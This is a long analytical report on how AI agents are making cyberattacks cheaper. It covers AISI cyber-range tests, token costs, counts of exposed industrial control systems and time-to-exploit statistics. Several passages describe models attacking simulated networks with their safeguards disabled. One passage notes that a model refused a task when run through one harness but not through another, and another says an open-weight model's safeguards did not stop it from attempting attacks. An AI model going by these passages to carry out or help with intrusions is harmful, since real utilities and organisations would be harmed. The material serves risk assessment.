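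Some of the conditions helped the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards, and a misconfigured router gave the agents a better starting position than AISI had intended. Automated protection was running on the machines, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them. The range was also smaller than most real networks and had no cloud services, users or old, forgotten equipment. Old equipment might give an agent more weaknesses to find or more dead ends to waste money on, and this test can't show which.

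The $168 paid for an attack on a network that specialists had tried to secure. A utility whose controller still has its factory password should take much less effort to break into, at least if the agent recognises the controller.

### What a larger budget buys

Longer runs cost more and succeed more often. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI worked with the AI security firm Irregular to give models up to 50 million tokens for each of a set of short security tasks. The average run cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. About 8% of the tasks were solvable only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

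Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. If a doubling added five points, going from 40% to 60% would take four doublings, or sixteen times the money. An attacker with many possible targets may do better to move on early, while one who wants a particular target has to keep spending.

Tests with small token budgets also underestimate what a model can do. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI found that no model completed The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens. When the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of task that the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from roughly 2 hours of expert work to 14.

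The same analysis found that an agent's token use grows almost in proportion to the time an expert would need for the task. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour's work takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. These figures come from the successful runs that used the fewest tokens, so they are closer to a minimum than to an average.

As a rough illustration, if a model uses three million tokens to do an hour of expert work, that work costs about $2.50 at the rate AISI gave for Claude Opus ($85 for 100 million tokens), compared with $60 for the person. At DeepSeek V4-Pro's rate it costs less than four cents, if that model can do the task at all. The hundredfold fall in the worked example lies between these two reductions. It is therefore a reasonable assumption for short jobs, though not yet for long attacks on well-defended networks. Much of probing consists of short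 jobs: recognising a product, comparing its version with the CVE catalogue, and deciding whether it deserves more attention.

Prices for work of a given difficulty are still falling. AISI compared pairs of models on tasks that both solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2, which came out four months later, cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which came out five months later, cost $0.28. The price fell 2.5-fold in one pair and 45-fold in the other, which suggests that the figures depend heavily on each company's pricing. AISI used advertised prices and ran the open-weight models through other providers, so it may have paid different amounts.

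Each generation of models can also complete longer tasks with the same number of tokens. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of tasks that models could complete with 2.5 million tokens had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. AISI can no longer measure this length accurately, because the longest tasks in its set take an expert 12 hours and both models completed nearly all of the long ones.

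### Industrial equipment

Most of these tests involve office computers and ordinary software. There is less evidence about industrial equipment such as pumps and valves, and little of it includes cost figures. AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial site. The later version of Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

*AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) summarises a much larger set of tests, which the security company Frenos published in October 2026. Frenos ran nearly 17,000 tests on ten AI models, including 2,520 attempts to draw up a complete plan of attack against industrial systems. Three models succeeded in roughly 90% of their attempts. Three others that Frenos classed as frontier models succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9%, below the 36.2% for the strongest foreign open-weight model. The strongest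 US open-weight model succeeded in 5.2%.

The models planned attacks but did not carry them out. Frenos gave them information about each target and asked them to assemble the steps, so the tests left out finding a system and much of the work of recognising it. Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison because Frenos did not name the models, and the company has an interest in the result because it sells security. But the setup was fairly simple, and Frenos co-founder Harry Thomas thinks a better one would have raised some of the scores. The wide spread between models is probably the most useful finding, and a model's general reputation was a poor guide to how well it planned these attacks.

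Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, reported on 1 September that, in tests, Anthropic's Claude could help hackers develop attack strategies against programmable logic controllers (PLCs) of the kind that water utilities use. This is more direct evidence about small utilities than a test on a simulated office network. But "help" can mean anything from a useful hint to most of the work, and the cost of an attack depends on how much Claude helped.

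The remaining barrier for attackers, according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026), is understanding the plant itself. The security firm Kaspersky expects this barrier to erode. It believes that industrial firms are putting their engineering problems to public AI models, and that attackers will eventually benefit from the knowledge that collects there. The Frenos scores don't test this prediction about how companies will use such data.

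### From cheaper runs to more attacks

A lower price per attempt should mean more attempts, but estimates of how many more rely mostly on expert guesswork. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a study led by SaferAI, estimates volume uplift, the change in the total number of attacks, for nine kinds of attack, given the AI of October 2025. The largest estimated increases were in phishing by amateurs and in data theft by attackers one level above them. The only decrease was in espionage by the most capable state institutions.

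The estimators expected AI to make spies attack less, partly because they thought the AI of the time would get in the way of highly skilled operators and sometimes mislead them. That judgement was about 2025 models and looks dated after the Zero Energy results.

The other part is a statistical effect. The researchers turned each estimate into an average by adding the lowest value, the highest value and four times the most likely value, then dividing by six. As an invented example, suppose the estimate without AI is most likely 10 attacks a year, with a range of 1 to 100. The average is 23.5. If an estimator thinks AI helps attackers a little, and so raises the most likely value to 11 but also narrows the range to 5 to 20, the average drops to 11.5. The forecast falls by about half even though the estimator expected slightly more attacks. The researchers believe that something like this happened,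 because the estimators often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the ones they had started from.

Nearly all of those estimators were language models simulating experts. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine kinds of attack, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. For that attack, the models' figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower than the humans'. The predicted fall in espionage is therefore weak evidence about spies' behaviour, and the predicted increases may well be too small.

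The ransomware results are relevant to organisations that relied on a low profile for protection. In the models, more attackers targeted small firms, while the number targeting large firms changed little. For infrastructure, more attackers turned to large targets, but successful attacks grew faster against small ones.

### What the price of a run leaves out

The cost of failed runs is the easiest omission to correct. Irregular proposes dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. At $85 per run, each success costs about $142 if six runs in ten succeed and $850 if one in ten does. The cost per success is falling quickly, since the best models went from completing none of their attacks on The Last Ones to completing most of them within a few months. AISI and Irregular found that cost per success falls and then rises as the budget for each run grows, because the extra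 money goes on runs that have already gone wrong.

False findings take time to dismiss. In the university experiment, five of the cheap ARTEMIS version's 11 reports were wrong, compared with two of 71 from all the people combined. If a person needed an hour to dismiss each false report, the five hours would cost $300, more than the $182 for the agent's ten hours. Defenders have to check reports before they change a working system, whereas an attacker can often just try the supposed weakness. The stronger version made only two false reports, so the cost of checking probably falls as models improve. But the later range tests scored completed attacks, so we can't tell from them how many false leads the agents followed.

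The best models are getting harder for attackers to use. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that the company's Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into forbidden hacking help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk face stricter limits. An attacker whose account is blocked loses time and needs a new identity. AISI's prices include none of this, because its testers used models with the safeguards off. Safeguards have also depended on the software around the model. Anthropic's coding agent refused the university task in Lin and colleagues' experiment, while ARTEMIS, using some of the same underlying models, did not.

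Open-weight models have no accounts to block, and their makers can't withdraw them after release. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks in the joint UK and US test. An attacker shut out of the leading models mainly faces a delay until open-weight models catch up. AISI found that this delay was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and has since shortened to 4 to 7 months, but it warns that open-weight models may not match the latest jumps so soon. Kimi K3's results support that caution. Given 41 known flaws in a widely used browser component, it never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, while the best models did so for 20 on average.

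The risk of detection has hardly changed, as far as anyone has measured it. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 52% on evading detection, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while its score for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 85% to 100%. It also failed against fully hardened targets. The risk of detection protects organisations that have somebody to read the alarms. It protects a utility without security staff much less, because even a conspicuous attacker may go unnoticed there.

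The remaining difficulty comes from equipment that doesn't behave as its manual describes. Neither a simulated site nor a supplied description is likely to include a plant's undocumented wiring or the repairs that only one operator remembers. There is no good measurement of whether AI is making this part of probing easier. Sabin notes that industrial systems can react badly to unexpected traffic and commands, so even a failed attack could interrupt an essential service. An agent that misjudges a controller might accidentally stop a pump, which would harm the town rather than the attacker.

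## Which systems are newly exposed?

A system can become newly exposed because somebody has just connected it to the internet, or because it has been reachable for years and is now worth attacking only because attacking it has become easier. Scans can detect only the first change, and published exposure counts measure only whether a machine responds to outside contact. Those counts have barely changed for industrial equipment since 2024, so if pump controllers are in more danger than they were, the main reason is that they have become easier to attack.

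### Counting industrial systems

The scanning company Censys counts industrial control systems (ICS), the part of operational technology that runs industrial processes, that are exposed to the internet. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) reports about 134,000 exposed hosts worldwide in early 2026, where a host is an internet address at which a machine answers. This is roughly 4% more than the 2024 figure of about 129,000. Censys' *Identifies over 145,000 exposed Industrial Control Systems (ICS) services worldwide* (2024) has a higher total because it counts services, and one machine can offer several. More than 48,000 of those services were in the US.

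North America has about 38% of the hosts. The US alone has 32%, or over 40,000. That is more than four times as many as Turkey, which is second. Europe's share fell from 36.5% in 2024 to 32%, while Asia's rose from 22% to 25%. By these percentages, Europe lost about 4,000 hosts and Asia gained about 5,000. France, Italy and Belgium account for around 85% of the European decline. Censys mentions new European security rules as a possible reason, but says its data can't establish the cause.

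Censys has already corrected these figures once. In July, Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported 138,000 devices from a preview of the same research. In August, Censys (2026) reinspected the hosts and removed some that were probably not real ICS devices. This lowered the count by 4,000, which is a small share of the total but nearly half of the apparent growth since 2024.

The security firm Bitsight gets a higher total. *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (Umbelino, 2026) counts the addresses that answer in 13 industrial protocols, the message formats such devices use. The monthly count peaked in January 2025 and stayed around 170,000 for the rest of the year. It never passed 200,000, although Bitsight's earlier trend had suggested it would. Including two more protocols raises the count to about 180,000, so the choice of protocols alone can add about 10,000 systems.

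Umbelino also found that exposure in Belgium fell steeply for several protocols, which supports the decline seen in the Censys data. Umbelino considers the pattern consistent with a deliberate clean-up, but the number of exposed building controls of one type rose by 80% in Belgium over the same period.

Other researchers' published totals range from under 70,000 to almost 20 million. Rodda and Mavroudis (2025), in *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks*, searched a different commercial index for 15 protocols. Mladenov, Erdődi and Smaragdakis (2025), in *All that Glitters is not Gold*, analysed raw Censys scans for 17 protocols. The largest figures come from Palo Alto Networks, Siemens and Idaho National Laboratory, as reported in Help Net Security's *Industrial networks continue to leak onto the internet*.

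| Source | Unit | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodda and Mavroudis | devices in one search index | 2025 | 68,243 |
| Censys | hosts | early 2026 | about 134,000 |
| Censys | services | 2024 | over 145,000 |
| Mladenov and colleagues | addresses, including decoys | 2024–25 | about 150,000 |
| Umbelino | addresses per month, 13 protocols | 2025 | about 170,000 |
| Help Net Security | addresses, broad definition | 2024 | 1.77 million |
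| Help Net Security | "devices and services" | 2024 | 19.6 million |

### Why the totals disagree

Most of the spread comes from different definitions. The figure of 19.6 million counts "devices and services", about 11 per address, yet Palo Alto Networks' *The Cartography of Risk* (2026) describes nearly 20 million "devices". Addresses rose by 41.6% in a year while devices and services rose by 332%, so much of the surge seems to be extra services at each address. Even 1.77 million addresses is ten times Bitsight's total. Ordinary web services make up the largest part of what the three organisations observed, which suggests that they counted many things other than pump controllers.

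Kopriva (2024), in *It appears that the number of industrial devices accessible from the internet*, compared three scanning services, which reported 61,700, 111,100 and 237,200 industrial systems in the same month. When Kopriva restricted the highest count to devices that use common industrial protocols, it fell to 106,200. Even for a single protocol, the three services' counts ranged from about 6,300 to 54,770.

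Several hosts can belong to one site. After attacks on more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota in July 2026, several firms published counts of one maker's controllers in the US. Censys counted 3,891 in April and 2,945 in July, while the security firm Flare counted 1,610. In *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks*, Cheek (2026) sampled 434 hosts and found that many had neighbouring addresses and gave identical replies, as several devices at one site would. Grouping the neighbours left 285 apparent installations. If the same ratio holds for all 2,945 hosts, they represent roughly 1,900 installations. The sample wasn't random, and Cheek puts the true number between 1,600 and 2,100.

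Changing addresses can make a count too high. Umbelino reports that ICS devices often get new addresses, so one device may appear several times in a year's total, and therefore prefers monthly figures. Cheek found that only 28 of 2,623 devices appeared at more than one address over a month. But many devices kept dropping off the internet and coming back, so a count at one moment gave 1,512 controllers and a month-long count gave 2,810. Cheek studied one maker's equipment in one country, so both accounts may be right. A utility that checks its own equipment once and finds nothing exposed may have checked while the connection was down.

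Decoys are a larger problem. Researchers and security firms run machines that imitate industrial equipment to watch attackers, and a scanner may mistake them for real equipment. Mladenov and colleagues judged about 15% of apparent ICS addresses to be decoys in April 2024 and 25% in January 2025. For some protocols the share was as high as 92%. Also in April 2024, Kopriva found that Censys had labelled only 307 of its 106,200 systems (0.3%) as decoys, and suspected that the real number was much higher.

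If the total was about 150,000 on both dates, the increase that Mladenov and colleagues found amounts to some 15,000 extra decoys, three times the growth in ICS hosts that Censys reports between 2024 and 2026. Censys has removed some false devices and Bitsight filters out the decoys it knows about, but the remaining decoys could still account for all of a 4% rise. Mladenov and colleagues also had low confidence in about a third of the decoys they identified.

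Scans also miss real equipment. Durumeric and colleagues cite a finding that only 3% of web services run on the standard port for web traffic, and say that scanning only the expected ports understates industrial exposure. Cheek searched separately for an older family of controllers and found 41 hosts in the US, of which 34 were missing from the usual data. The number is tiny, but a study of neglected infrastructure should include equipment this old. There is no reason to expect the missing controllers to offset the decoys that inflate the count.

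### What "reachable" leaves open

A reachable device may be well protected. Cheek's data show that a controller responds and usually what model it is, but not its software version, whether it has a good password, or what it controls. Rodda and Mavroudis examined the version information that devices give out and found many running old software with critical vulnerabilities that had been public for years. This is stronger evidence that devices are vulnerable, though it doesn't test whether an attack would work.

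Some industrial equipment is easy to exploit once an attacker can reach it. Umbelino notes that nearly all the protocols in the study have secure versions but that few sites use them, partly because the hardware can stay in service for 20 to 30 years. A device without a secure version may accept commands from anyone who can send them. In Cheek's account of the July attacks on water systems, the attackers got in because the controllers were reachable, without exploiting a software flaw.

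The counts also show almost nothing about who owns the equipment. About 70% of ICS hosts sit on consumer and mobile networks, where the public registration names the telephone company. Cheek points out that even the location is unreliable, because a mobile address often leads to the carrier's regional hub. The 2024 Censys research provides limited evidence about ownership, linking 34% of one type of operator screen to water and wastewater and 23% to agriculture. Nobody can tell from such data how many of the 134,000 hosts belong to small water utilities.

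No one knows how many industrial devices exist either, so the exposed share is unknown. Umbelino uses industrial energy consumption as a rough substitute for the number of devices. Portugal has about 1,100 exposures and the UK 2,600, but by Bitsight's energy figures Portugal has around 13 per terawatt-hour of industrial consumption and the UK about three. This measure overstates exposure in countries with a lot of light industry, which have many devices but use little energy.

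### AI services

Publicly reachable AI software has grown much faster than industrial equipment. In its preview, Censys counted about 183,000 addresses with such software in October 2025 and over 294,000 nine months later, which would be July 2026, although Cybersecurity Dive dates the second count to early 2026. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the final figures as 164,088 and 267,915. These are about a tenth lower despite covering 44 products instead of 43, so Censys presumably changed how it counted. Both versions show growth of just over 60%, which is probably more reliable than either set of totals.

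The growth can be very sudden. The makers of one AI agent that people install on their own machines released its first control panel on 5 January 2026. Six days later Censys found two of these panels on the public internet, and by 7 April it had found 85,478. The most common product in the survey, a tool for linking AI agents to other services, had 113,926 hosts. Of those that reported a version, 76.1% ran one with at least one critical vulnerability. These systems are new to the internet but aren't obscure, which affects how much cheaper probing changes their exposure to attack.

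### Systems that weren't worth the trouble

The effect of cheaper probing on a system depends on what kept attackers away before. They left a sports club's website or a program with a few hundred users alone mostly because they had little to gain. Such systems are probably the largest group that cheaper probing newly exposes.

This group also has the poorest data. There seems to be no published count of small organisations' websites by their value to an attacker, and a scan can't measure that value. The figures for the self-hosted AI agent allow a rough illustration, using Carlini and colleagues' formula and the invented prices from the earlier example. If each installation is worth $1 to an attacker, an exploit that costs $20,000 breaks even at 20,000 installations and one that costs $2,000 breaks even at 2,000. At the average rate at which the exposed panels multiplied, installations would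 have grown from 2,000 to 20,000 in under three weeks, so the cheaper exploit would have made the product worth attacking only that much sooner.

By contrast, a program that stays at 5,000 users for ten years becomes worth attacking only because the cost has fallen. It is newly exposed in the full sense, provided attackers can turn access into money.

### Unfamiliar equipment

Water controls, building controls and refrigeration were hard to attack partly because few attackers understood them. Censys wrote in 2024 that attacks using industrial protocols were less common and needed specialised knowledge. The tests on planning industrial attacks indicated that AI agents supply some of that knowledge, so this is the clearest case of AI directly weakening a protection.

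The obscurity of industrial protocols already gave less protection than it seemed to. More than 80% of ICS hosts also run an ordinary service such as a web page or remote login, according to Pogorelec, so an attacker may not need to understand the industrial protocol. Fewer than 27,000 of the 134,000 hosts offer only industrial services. Umbelino also describes manufacturers building web servers and cloud connections into newer controllers.

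The equipment is also less varied than Florêncio and Herley's argument about diversity requires. A firm that installs controllers for twenty customers often sets them all up alike. In Umbelino's example, an attacker who gets into one can use the same credentials on the other nineteen. A small utility's system may therefore be unusual on the internet but standard for its installer. Attacks on such groups were always partly scalable, and AI mainly reduces the effort of working out the first site.

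Recognising control systems had started to take less work before AI agents arrived. Rodda and Mavroudis showed that software could automatically pick out operators' control screens from screenshots that a search service had collected. Earlier methods required manual work or produced too many false matches to be practical on a large scale.

In October 2026, attackers tampered with remote refrigeration controllers at French supermarkets, and Paris prosecutors counted around 700 victims (Martin, *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe*, 2026). The French cybersecurity agency said the attacks affected controllers of several brands. On 2 November, a second wave spoiled stock in six more countries, including at more than 50 stores in Belgium. Hackers had probed the systems weeks before the attacks, according to Euronews (*Hackers probed Europe’s fridge systems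 weeks before cyberattacks*, 2026).

Nobody had identified the attackers when Martin wrote, and ABC News' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026) described officials as still scrambling to understand the attacks the next day. There is no public evidence that AI was involved. The attacks show that somebody was willing to learn about freezer controls and found hundreds of them within reach. Changing a temperature takes much less engineering knowledge than running a water treatment plant, so an attacker who breaks into a controller may be able to do damage with little understanding of the process behind it.

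Censys (2026) found that exposure of four device types that attackers have singled out before fell by 2.8% to 30.9% between June 2025 and March 2026. The total amount of other unfamiliar equipment exposed is roughly flat, but its unfamiliarity is becoming less of a protection.

### Systems that nobody remembers

Some forgotten servers escape attack because attackers haven't noticed them. Pogorelec reports that Censys tracked four common business products from January 2024 to May 2026. For each product, the share of hosts running the oldest versions changed by about one percentage point or less. The most likely explanation is that people abandoned these installations and will never upgrade them.

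A much larger group runs FTP, an old file-transfer service. HEAL Security's *Nearly 6 Million Internet-Facing FTP Servers Still Exposed in 2026, Censys Warns* (2026), a summary of Censys research, reports just under six million hosts, down about 40% from 10.1 million in 2024. Many run the service because a hosting platform turned it on by default, so their owners may not know about it. A fall this large can happen without any effort by the owners, for example when a platform changes its settings.

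CISA warned in July 2026 that operators, suppliers or installers may have added cellular modems to industrial systems without documenting them, and that routine checks of a utility's attack surface may leave these modems out.

Cheaper probing makes more difference to systems that nobody has identified than to forgotten servers running common products, which search services already list and any interested attacker can find. Cheek found 62,060 US hosts that answered on one port associated with industrial equipment, and one search service had identified the product on only about 1,950 of them. The rest included web servers, home routers and a webcam, but also some controllers that Censys recognised and the other service had missed. To find out which of the rest are industrial, somebody would have to look at about 60,000 machines individually. At four cents a machine, which is what the cheaper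 ARTEMIS run cost on the university network, a superficial look at all of them would cost about $2,400. A person who gave each machine five minutes would need about 5,000 hours, which would cost $300,000 at $60 an hour. Defenders could make the same saving, though they still wouldn't know whom to tell about most of these machines.

### Popular equipment that was never safe

Common routers, firewalls and other devices at the edge of office networks had none of these protections. They were so numerous that exploits for them were worth developing long before AI, and Mirai had already hijacked such devices automatically. They remain among the main targets, and Umbelino cites one group that turned flaws in them into working attacks within days of a public demonstration. AI may speed this up, but it hardly changes whether a popular firewall is worth attacking, so these devices are not newly exposed.

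Much of the new AI software was connected to the internet only recently, but it is popular enough that attackers would target it even if probing had not become easier. Two of the fastest-growing products in the Censys preview already had flaws on CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list, and their exposed installations had grown by 169% and 97% in nine months.

A single site can combine popular and obscure equipment. In Cheek's data, 4,131 hosts worldwide appeared to be one maker's controllers, but at least 1,503 of them were cellular modems from two common product lines, with the controller connected behind them. An attacker may therefore reach a utility through a mass-market modem that many attackers know well, even if the utility reasonably thinks that few would understand the old pump controller behind it.

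## How quickly are known flaws exploited, and how quickly are they repaired?

Owners of popular firewalls and routers have little time to install a patch once a flaw becomes public, but it is hard to establish how little. Security firms measure time to exploit, the time between a flaw's disclosure and its first known use in an attack. Their latest figures range from 80 days to minus seven, a negative figure meaning that attacks began before disclosure. The evidence on repairs is more consistent, showing that they often take weeks and that many old systems are never repaired.

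The lowest figure comes from Mandiant, Google's incident response business, whose *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates a mean time to exploit of −7 days for 2025. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the earlier values as 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024. The security firm Rapid7 (2026) found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs) fell from 8.5 days to 5.0 in 2025. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), which uses the firm's own, longer KEV list, reports a median of 120 days for 2025 and 80 days for the first half of 2026.

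| Source | Flaws counted | Clock starts | Clock stops | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kutscher, for Mandiant | flaws that Mandiant tracked as exploited | release of the patch | first known exploitation | mean of −7 days, 2025 |
| Rapid7 | flaws on CISA's KEV list | publication | listing by CISA | median of 5.0 days, 2025 |
| VulnCheck | flaws of any age with their first evidence of attacks in the period | publication of the CVE entry | earliest evidence of exploitation | median of 80 days, January to June 2026 |

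### How a mean can be negative

Mandiant measures time to exploitation from the release of the patch, so an attack before the patch has a negative time. In an invented example, attackers exploit ten flaws, seven of them 19 days before the patch and three 21 days after it. The times add up to −70 days, so the mean is −7 days. If only four of the ten attacks came before the patch, with the same intervals, the mean would be +5 days. The mean can therefore fall by 12 days because zero-days make up a larger share of the attacks, even if neither interval changes.

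*Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), a post on a Google security forum, reports that 97 of the 138 flaws disclosed in 2023 that Mandiant tracked as exploited were zero-days. The mean time to exploit that year was five days, down from 32 days in 2021–22, according to SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google's Mandiant*. The drop could reflect a rise in zero-days, faster attacks on flaws that already have a patch, or both.

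Patching quickly can protect an owner only from attacks on flaws that already have a patch. Mandiant counted 41 exploited flaws of this kind in 2023. Attackers were most likely to begin exploiting them within a month of the patch, and had begun exploiting nearly all of them within six months, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*.

A patch is still useful after a zero-day attack, because other attackers go on to exploit the same flaw. The three flaws that attackers exploited most often in Mandiant's 2025 investigations were all zero-days in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft. At least two groups used the Microsoft flaw before the patch came out, and three more used it afterwards.

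CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*, an article on the 2023 figures, points out that victims and investigators often don't publish the date of the first attack, or give only the month or quarter. Some of the intervals are therefore estimates, and the true ones may be shorter.

Mandiant's definition of a zero-day also leaves out products past their end of support. This makes sense for a measure that counts from the patch's release, since a flaw in an abandoned router would otherwise remain a zero-day for ever. But it makes the most quoted figure on the speed of attacks largely irrelevant to equipment that can't be patched.

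### Five days or eighty

Rapid7 and VulnCheck both measure median times from publication, yet their results differ by a factor of 16. Rapid7 uses CISA's list of flaws, and VulnCheck uses its own. In 2025, CISA added 245 flaws in 146 products, while VulnCheck added 884 flaws in 672 products, according to *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026). CISA concentrates on flaws that matter to federal agencies, which tend to be in widely used products. Rapid7's median also depends on how quickly CISA adds a flaw to its list, so it would fall if CISA worked faster, even if attackers did nothing differently.

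The age of the flaws matters even more. VulnCheck counts a flaw when evidence of an attack first appears, however old the flaw is. Leaving out flaws more than a year old from its published breakdown lowers the median for early 2026 from 80 days to less than a month. Mandiant's 2023 set could not have included a flaw first exploited three years after disclosure, because it contained only flaws disclosed that year and the analysis came out in October 2024.

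The three results are compatible because attackers often exploit a prominent flaw within days, or before there is a patch, while evidence of attacks on many less prominent flaws takes months or years to appear.

### Has exploitation surged?

VulnCheck's data are the most useful for judging the effect of AI, because they run to June 2026. The table groups its KEVs by the time between publication and the first evidence of an attack. (The top row includes two flaws in each period that had no published CVE entry.)

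| First evidence of exploitation | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days after | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 to 365 days after | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| 1 to 2 years after | 92 (10%) | 56 (11%) |
| 2 to 4 years after | 117 (13%) | 37 (7%) |
| More than 4 years after | 111 (13%) | 55 (11%) |
| Total | 884 | 495 |

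The median fell from 120 days to 80 because flaws more than a year old made up less of the total and flaws between one month and one year old made up more. But the share of KEVs with evidence of attacks within 31 days of publication hardly changed, from 38.0% in 2025 to 38.6% in early 2026. The share with evidence by publication day fell from about 29% to 23.4%, roughly its 2024 level. VulnCheck also counts about 200 CVEs with evidence of exploitation within 31 days in the first half of 2026, compared with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025 by the same half-yearly method.

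The increase in the second row does look like an acceleration. In six months, evidence of attacks appeared between 1 and 31 days after publication for 75 flaws, almost as many as in all of 2025. If AI made it easier to turn a public description of a flaw into a working exploit, the increase should appear here. But a drop in the top row offsets it, and the two changes may be connected. If evidence of an attack surfaces three days late, a flaw moves from the top row to the second even though the attacker did nothing differently. Another half-year of data would help to settle which explanation is right.

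The number of published flaws has grown much faster than the number with evidence of attacks. New CVEs rose by 45% over the previous six months and new KEVs by 10%, so the ratio of KEVs to CVEs fell to 1.4%, from a peak of 2.7% in the second half of 2023. The ratio fell because, for most of the additional flaws, no attack had yet been noticed and reported, not because there were fewer attacks.

VulnCheck also looked at flaws that researchers had found with AI. It combined a list kept at Berkeley with its own record of flaws credited to Anthropic, whose Project Glasswing searches for them. Of the 1,061 flaws, 14 (1.3%) were confirmed to have been exploited. VulnCheck considers this close to the overall rate of 1.4% and sees no sign that flaws found with AI are especially dangerous.

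That comparison is only rough. The 1.3% is the share of one set of flaws, those found with AI, that were exploited. The 1.4% is the number of new KEVs, including those for very old flaws, divided by the number of CVEs published in the same months. That ratio implies that about 35,000 CVEs were published in the half-year. About 200 of them, or 0.6%, had evidence of exploitation within a month. The flaws found with AI were exploited somewhat more often than that, though many had probably been public for longer than a month. Because only 14 of them were exploited, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%.

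A more basic difficulty is that the count of 14 includes only flaws that somebody reported, mostly so that the maker could fix them. An attacker who finds a flaw with AI has no reason to ask for a CVE number. Attackers can also use AI to exploit flaws that people found, so the count can't measure how much AI helps them.

Patrick Garrity, who wrote both VulnCheck reports, concludes in the later one that AI-assisted discovery and the abilities of the leading models "have been overhyped relative to the evidence available today". He calls the impact "real but modest". He also concedes that exploitation often comes months or years after disclosure, and that the picture may change as strong models become more widely available. No model had completed AISI's simulated company attack until April 2026, less than three months before the end of the period covered by VulnCheck's data. The data are good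 evidence that no surge had appeared by June, but much weaker evidence about what happened afterwards.

Counts of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs) also measure how many flaws are exploited, not how many attacks occur. If an AI agent used one old flaw against ten thousand small organisations, it would add at most one entry to the list, and none if the flaw was already there. Attacks could therefore increase while the number of KEVs stayed level. Cheaper probing might well have this effect, since Carlini and colleagues expect attackers to gain from going after many minor targets.

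Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), a press release from the US telecoms company, says AI has cut the time to exploit known flaws from months to hours. Verizon gives no measurement to support this and acknowledges that the data come from before the latest advances in AI. Kutscher does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches became the direct result of AI. Mandiant's mean time to exploit had already fallen from 63 days to five by 2023, so capable AI agents can't explain most of that fall.

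### Which products attackers exploit

Network edge devices, such as firewalls and the systems that let staff connect from home, appeared most often on VulnCheck's list in 2025. Content management systems, the programs that run websites, came second and open-source software third. In the first half of 2026, content management systems came first with a third of new entries, a larger share than VulnCheck had seen before.

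Most of these were flaws in plugins for WordPress, a popular program for building websites. A plugin may have only a few thousand users, so attackers may be starting to work through software that used to be too obscure to target. Better record-keeping is at least as likely an explanation. The number of exploited flaws rose sharply from 2024, when firms that specialise in WordPress security began assigning many more CVE numbers to plugins. Two of those firms, Patchstack and Wordfence, were the first to report exploitation of 90 of the 495 flaws. There were certainly real attacks too, and the Australian Signals Directorate, a government cyber agency, warned of a large campaign against website software.

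AI products reached VulnCheck's top ten categories for early 2026 with 28 KEVs, but industrial control systems did not. Their absence is weak evidence that water utilities are safe. A KEV list is a better guide to the risks facing a website than to those facing a pump controller, because it omits intrusions that exploit no software flaw, like those Cheek describes in Minnesota.

### Old flaws

For 148 of the 495 KEVs in early 2026, the first evidence of exploitation appeared more than a year after publication, and for 55 of them, more than four years after. These older flaws are the most relevant to neglected infrastructure, because the systems that still have them are the ones nobody updated. If AI has made it worthwhile to attack systems that used to be left alone, evidence of that should appear among these flaws.

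There were 320 such flaws in 2025, an average of 160 per half-year, so the rate fell slightly while AI agents were improving quickly. These flaws also fell from 36% to 30% of all KEVs.

The drop isn't reliable evidence either, because the counts depend on who is monitoring attacks. Garrity reports that the monitoring service CrowdSec became a source for the list in 2025 and grew significantly during the year. In October, VulnCheck began using its own canaries, real vulnerable machines that it puts online to record attacks. On its first day, a new sensor may detect an attack that had gone unnoticed for five years. The new sources could therefore have added old attacks to the 2025 figures, which would make the following half-year look quieter than it was. Canaries recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws in early 2026, and only 12 of the 61 were on CISA's list.

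A late CVE number causes the opposite error. VulnCheck itself issued the numbers for 81 of the 884 flaws in the 2025 figures, and Garrity mentions spending a lot of time on those for camera systems, whose makers often handle disclosure poorly. If an old camera's flaw gets its number only after somebody notices the attacks, it enters the table as exploited by publication day, like a zero-day, even though the camera may have been vulnerable for ten years. The figure of 148 therefore leaves out some of the oldest equipment.

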